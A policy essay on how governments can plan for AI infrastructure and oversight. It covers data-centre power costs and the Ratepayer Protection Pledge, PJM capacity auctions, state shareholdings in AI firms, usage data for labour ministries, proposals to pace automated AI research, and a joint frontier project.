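A developer can train a frontier model in months, but much of what AI depends on takes longer than the three years a hospital might need to change its encryption. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. An apprentice electrician who starts in January 2027 will typically qualify in about 2031. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models more than five years later.

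Governments have to plan power lines, courses and laws for models that nobody has designed yet. Developers and their investors know more about what is coming, but they change their plans every few months.

### Sums promised and sums spent

Many of the figures ministers see come from announcements of what companies hope to do. A ministry deciding whether a region needs a new power line should give very different weights to the following four figures.

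| Figure | What it is | What a planner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture (January 2025) | An announced intention | How large the backers want to build |
| Up to $100 billion from Nvidia for OpenAI (September 2025) | A letter of intent; Nvidia told shareholders two months later that a final agreement was not assured | That the two companies were negotiating |
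| About $895 billion of future spending by Anthropic (November 2026) | Commitments disclosed in a securities filing | What the company has promised its suppliers |
| $72 billion of capital spending by Meta in 2025 | Money spent, from the company's accounts | Buildings and equipment that exist or are on the way |

Even a signed commitment depends on someone's ability to pay. Fortune, which reported Anthropic's filing, put the company's revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money. Investors' confidence in an AI company therefore matters to a utility about to build a substation for it.

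### The electricity pledge

On 4 March 2026 seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at a White House event: OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Anthropic did not sign; five days earlier, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using it. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies will build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centres and pay for the grid upgrades. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. The other promises concern local hiring and backup generation in emergencies.

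Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), goes further. In it, the companies "guarantee" that data centres' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. It sets no penalty and does not require the companies to report.

A company can pay its whole bill and still break that guarantee. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions for capacity, a promise to have power available in a future year. In a simple capacity auction, every supplier earns the same price. Suppose existing customers need 100 units at $10 each and pay $1,000. A data centre then adds demand for two units, and the auction has to accept more expensive power stations, which raises the price to $12. The data centre pays $24 for its own units, but existing customers now pay $1,200 for their 100. New supply would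 prevent this only if it were available by the time the data centre's demand began.

PJM's independent market monitor estimates that existing and forecast data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four capacity auctions (Utility Dive, 2026). That was nearly half of all the charges, according to Howland (2026) in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Data centres do not explain the whole rise in prices, though. The wholesale cost of power in PJM rose by 46% in a year, to $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, and the monitor traced $10.48 of that to data centres' effect on capacity charges. This figure excludes their effect on the price of electricity itself and on transmission.

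Data centres can also lower electricity bills. In *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, Burgess (2026) argues that because a utility has many fixed costs, its rates should fall when sales grow faster than costs. Burgess adds that some utilities are combining old, lower sales figures with new cost estimates to lock in higher rates. The argument is strongest where the grid has spare capacity, but PJM has been missing its reserve targets.

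#### Who can enforce it

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, has no authority to enforce the pledge. The analyst Nick Zenkin told Latitude Media that state commissions could write its terms into their rules, but that "nothing in the pledge requires them to". Unless a commission did so, Zenkin said, the pledge was "basically a big press event". RAP, a group that advises on energy regulation, viewed the pledge more favorably, as a constructive guide for the people negotiating the actual terms.

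States have begun to provide those terms through large-load tariffs, which set special rates and conditions for very big electricity customers. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) judge that the pledge and these tariffs make a viable framework if state legislatures and regulators follow through. They warn that cheaper electricity would not end public opposition, because people also object to data centres' use of resources, their effect on local life and AI itself.

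In July Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, utilities and data-centre builders. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) said the pledge would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses, and the White House counts more than 300 participating organisations. This is an improvement because governors and utilities can put the promises into binding contracts, which the original seven signatories could not do alone. But the new signatories, like the original seven, have only made pledges.

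Congress has moved more cautiously. On 16 September, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require state regulators to consider a rule on data centres' costs but let them decide whether to adopt it, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) said the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing. If the Senate does not act on the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

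#### Demand that vanished

Nobody knows how much electricity data centres will use, and customers pay for the uncertainty. The Salata Institute at Harvard cites an estimate that data centres' share of American power use could grow from about 4.5% to between 9% and 17% by 2030. Over three PJM auctions, forecasts of data-centre demand beyond what already existed accounted for $21.3 billion, or 45% of the total cost, Utility Dive reported.

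PJM tried to fill the expected gap in two stages. In June PJM (2026) invited power suppliers and data-centre developers into a non-binding matching process, in which it would introduce them and let them negotiate. A central purchase would then cover the remaining shortfall. In July PJM (2026) set out its board's decision that a project that found no match could bid in the purchase, but a bidder could not leave the purchase to make a private deal. The rule makes clear when talks end and a binding commitment begins, which the British government's "Scan" phase for the GOV.UK assistant left unclear.

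The pledge was supposed to have settled who would pay, but the purchase raised that question again. PJM's board warned that if states set no rules, it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned", according to Utility Dive. FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the auction, which had been due to open on 30 September (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The revised version would open bidding on 1 March 2027 and name the winners on 10 May, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026).

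By November most of the projected shortfall had disappeared. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers, and that analysts thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts instead of 6,800. If PJM had bought the full amount in October, its customers could have spent years paying for power stations that nobody needed.

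A developer can request power at almost no cost, so a request is weak evidence that it will build. A company that wants one site can approach five utilities, and a careless forecaster will count the site five times. According to Utility Dive, PJM's staff suggested having utilities ask about duplicate proposals and requiring large customers to post financial security for the capacity they plan to buy. Requiring security is a good remedy because a developer will not put up money for four sites it doesn't intend to build. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that such measures are spreading, but lists utilities' profit model among the obstacles. Utilities typically earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to question a high forecast.

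### A one-gigawatt site

A one-gigawatt data centre running at 80% of capacity on average uses about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8), roughly as much as 650,000 American homes. That electricity would cost about $817 million a year at PJM's average wholesale cost for the first seven months of 2026, compared with $558 million at the previous year's price.

These bills are small compared with the cost of the site. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said that a gigawatt of AI computing costs $50 billion or more to build. Spread over five years, roughly the useful life of the chips, $50 billion comes to about $830 million a month. So a month's delay after the equipment has arrived costs the developer about as much as a year's electricity. A promise to pay for power is therefore fairly cheap to keep, and an early connection is the most valuable thing a grid operator can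 offer in return for honest information.

The table lists what information each party would need to share, and with whom. The dates are based on an assumed four years for the grid operator to connect the site, but connection times vary a good deal from place to place.

| When | Developer | Investors | Grid operator | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years before opening | Tells the grid operator the size and every alternative site it has applied for | Tell the developer how much they will provide, and on what conditions | Tells the developer the likely connection date and the new lines needed | Tells all three which permits and chip-export rules apply |
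| Two years before | Pays a deposit and reports its orders for chips and generators | Confirm to the grid operator that the money is in place | Gives the ministry a new regional forecast | Tells colleges how many electricians the region will need |
| Six months before | Tells the grid operator which computing work it can pause, and how quickly | Tell the ministry about any new foreign shareholder | Tells the developer which hours are likely to be tight | Tells both who gets power first in an emergency |
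| Every quarter after opening | Reports actual use against the forecast | Warn of plans to expand, sell or withdraw | Reports what other customers have paid for upgrades | Publishes a summary and warns of changes in the law |

Investors are the most likely to be missing from these talks, although they may be the first to know that a project is in trouble. Suppose the lines for this site cost $200 million a year, which the utility recovers through a charge on each unit of electricity. If the developer's funding runs out and the site runs at 40%, the charge brings in only $100 million and other customers pay the rest. Under the rates described in the pledge, the developer owes the full $200 million even if the site is idle. But a bankrupt developer can't pay, so the grid operator also needs a guarantee from someone with enough money to cover the debt.

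Discussing when the site can pause work could save everyone a good deal of money. A grid has to meet demand in its worst hours, which may be only a few dozen a year. If the site cut its use by half a gigawatt for 50 hours, it would give up 25 gigawatt-hours, or 0.4% of its annual consumption. Planning those cuts would take both the site's engineers, who know which training jobs can stop for an afternoon, and the grid operator, who knows when the cuts are most needed.

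Some costs will stay in dispute however well the parties communicate. Paullin (2026) points out in *Are data centers really paying their share?* that a local line is fairly easy to trace to one data centre, but regional upgrades serve many customers across several states. Power stations also need income for longer than the current market guarantees it. The State of New Jersey concluded in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) that one-year price signals alone do not attract enough investment in new supply, but warned that longer commitments put existing customers at risk.

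### States as shareholders

Some of the investors are backed by states. When Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, it listed GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and the Qatar Investment Authority among its backers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and is a founding investor in Stargate.

Investors can influence a company even without a board seat. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that taking money from Gulf states would probably enrich "dictators", but that it was hard to stay at the frontier without it. He wanted the investors to have no control, but acknowledged that the hope of further investment could still give them some soft power. The theory of relational contracts also predicts this influence, because a company that expects to need more funding has a reason to keep its investors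 happy.

One state can have several roles in its dealings with an AI company, as the United Arab Emirates does with OpenAI. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would help build a one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. The chairman of MGX, which invests in OpenAI, also chairs G42, the company building the site, and is the country's national security adviser. If OpenAI discovered an attempt to steal a model from the site, the official it needed to tell would also represent its investor and its landlord.

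Western governments are acquiring similar conflicts of interest. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company in grants and contracts. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But it buys Intel's chips and decides whether Intel's rivals may export theirs. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the proceeds. An official who believes such a sale is dangerous now has to oppose Nvidia and also persuade the government to give up its share.

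A state that owns shares in an AI developer could be strongly tempted to keep quiet about faults in its models. Suppose a state owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion, and its testing institute finds a fault that would delay the next model and cut the company's value by 2%. The state would lose $1 billion on paper, more than ten times UK AISI's annual budget. Even without an order, the institute's director could feel pressure to keep quiet, because a government ministry sets the institute's budget.

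Norway relaxed the ethical standard for its sovereign wealth fund partly because the fund held so much stock in large technology firms. In November 2025 parliament suspended the ethical guidelines under which the fund sells shares in companies, after the finance minister warned that they might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology firms. There was a respectable argument for the suspension, since those firms make up a large part of the world's stock market and the fund pays for Norwegian public services.

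The European Union is putting public money into computing centres. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told EU leaders that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. That is a little over €4 billion each, less than a tenth of what a gigawatt site costs. The Commission will also have to enforce the AI Act against any European developer that trains a model in a gigafactory. A start-up that depends on these centres may be frank with the Commission because it needs the help, or guarded because the Commission can fine it.

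A state can keep all of these roles but separate them. The fund that owns the shares should not receive test results before the public does, and the testers should not report to the minister responsible for the fund's returns. Britain, which has both a state AI fund and a testing institute, could publish a one-page rule requiring this. Stock-market listings make such a rule more urgent. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, an official who hears about its next model may hold information that would be illegal to trade on.

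### Is AI the new oil?

Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* compares public spending on AI with earlier government support for oil, coal and tobacco. In those industries, it argues, governments paid to build up companies that later harmed their citizens, and accountability came too late. It points to Britain's £1 billion for AI infrastructure, the EU's plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, and Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. It also criticises offers by OpenAI and Anthropic to serve the US government for as little as $1, which smaller companies can't match and which make the software hard to remove later.

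Privacy International records several defences that governments give for these arrangements. British officials called their work with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement" because they intended to develop the tools further, not use them off the shelf. This is a weak reply, since a department that builds on a company's model still depends on that company. Governments also argue that AI will save public money by taking over routine paperwork. That may well be true, but it is a reason to buy the software and does not show that the terms are good. The American reply on privacy is more specific, and an auditor could check it. The agency behind USAi, a platform on which federal staff can try several companies' models, says that staff data does not go back to the companies for training.

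The comparison with oil fits some of this spending better than the rest. A shareholding differs from a subsidy in that taxpayers gain if the company does well, and a purchase at least gets them a service. Privacy International does not distinguish between these, and it asserts regulatory capture without identifying a decision that was changed by money. But it is right about dependence. Governments found it hard to regulate oil companies partly because jobs, taxes and pensions relied on them. A state with a stake in a developer, a ministry that runs on its software and a region that relies on its data centre for income would be in much the same position.

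### What usage data can tell a labour ministry

Under the memorandum Australia signed in 2026, Anthropic shares data from its Economic Index with the government. To produce the index, Anthropic uses software to match a sample of conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. The company also estimates whether people hand over whole tasks or work through them with Claude. In September 2025, the index put Australians' use of Claude at about four times what their working-age population would predict.

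A labour ministry can learn from this which tasks people bring to AI first, and where. If the share of accounting conversations in which the user hands over the whole task rises from 30% to 60% in a year, officials have good reason to visit some accounting firms. Employment statistics would show the consequences much later, if at all.

But the ministry cannot tell from the data what happened to anybody's job. If conversations about bookkeeping double, the same bookkeepers may be using Claude twice as much, café owners may be doing their own books for the first time, or a firm may have dismissed its bookkeeper. Users may also have switched from ChatGPT, in which case nothing in the economy has changed. A company's decision not to replace someone who retires would not appear in the conversations.

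Anthropic chooses the data, and it would rather show that people find Claude useful than that Claude puts them out of work. Even an honest index covers only one company's customers.

Australia is well placed to fill the gap, because almost every employer reports wages to the tax office each payday. Statisticians could compare hiring and pay in occupations where people delegate many tasks to AI with hiring and pay in similar occupations where they do not. They would need the same figures from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, in one format and at the same intervals. The ministry could ask for those figures now, since a college that starts planning a course in 2027 may not produce graduates before 2031.

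### The pace of AI research

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A data centre that applies for a large grid connection today may well open after that. If AI speeds up AI research, every other plan in this section has to change too, so governments have begun to hear proposals for controlling the pace.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is more credible than a company's statement would be, because the signatories see their employers' unreleased work and many presumably own shares that a slowdown would hurt. Asking for tools first was also sensible, since a government that agrees to slow down needs some way to check that its rivals have done the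 same.

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

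Axios reported that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The objection has some force, because Anthropic already has evaluators from METR in its offices and could meet that requirement more easily than a rival starting from nothing. But the waiting period would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, and in November that could easily have been Anthropic. Congress could address much of Sacks's objection by applying the law only to frontier developers.

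Competition from abroad is a more serious difficulty. Researchers could keep working with the older model during a 90-day wait, but nobody knows how much progress they would lose. If they lost all of it, the wait could use up the whole American lead, because Chinese models are perhaps 90 days behind.

To apply such a rule, a government would have to know how much of the research AI is doing. OpenAI published some measures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

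If tasks of this kind fill half of a researcher's week and the agents' successes need no checking, a 46% success rate saves 23% of the week. The researcher then works about 1.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.77), which is a 30% speedup rather than a 46% one. At a 90% success rate, the researcher would work about 1.8 times as fast. Checking the agents' work would lower both estimates, while new experiments that nobody had time for before could raise them. OpenAI also decides which tasks to hand over, so the success rate could rise because the agents improved or because staff learned what to give them. A government that wanted to rely on the measure would need a fixed set of tasks, run every quarter at each company, with an outsider checking the scores.

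### Building frontier AI together

A government could help build the models itself instead of trying to follow private plans. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a public–private partnership, led by the United States and including its allies, that would carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. The partners would begin with a pilot project and increase their investment as they learned from it. They would later absorb the remaining private projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Access to advanced chips would give companies and countries a reason to join.

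Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. Cost is another part of the argument, because if trends continued, a training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, which few companies could afford.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a more nationalist version: a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see such a project as a threat and might sabotage it. Including allies, as Belfield suggests, would make the project look less like one country's bid for dominance, though that might not matter much to Beijing.

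The argument from cost has weakened for the United States since 2024. Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $895 billion, so private companies can evidently raise money on this scale, at least while investors stay confident. The argument still holds for most allies, since Europe's entire gigafactory plan would not pay for a single one-gigawatt site.

Ownership would also make oversight harder. A government that co-owned the only frontier project would be testing its own model and could not compare the answers of rival developers. A partnership would not remove the disagreement that ended the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. If the United States wanted to use the shared model for surveillance and Germany did not, the partners would need a rule for deciding, agreed before the model existed.

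A joint project at one site would be easier to guard than five separate sites, but a thief who got in could take everything. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company's defences could be relied on to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a hostile state, and a joint project staffed from a dozen countries would have more people to vet.

Belfield concedes that the case depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. If better methods let a small group train a frontier model cheaply, the partnership would control very little, despite owning very expensive buildings.

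The pilot is the most useful part of the proposal, and it doesn't have to involve training a model. Allied governments could pay for one secure site where developers bring unreleased models for testing, with staff from several countries and written rules on who sees the results. This would cost far less than a training run and would not change the companies' ownership. Allies that now get no early warning about dangerous models would have staff present during testing.
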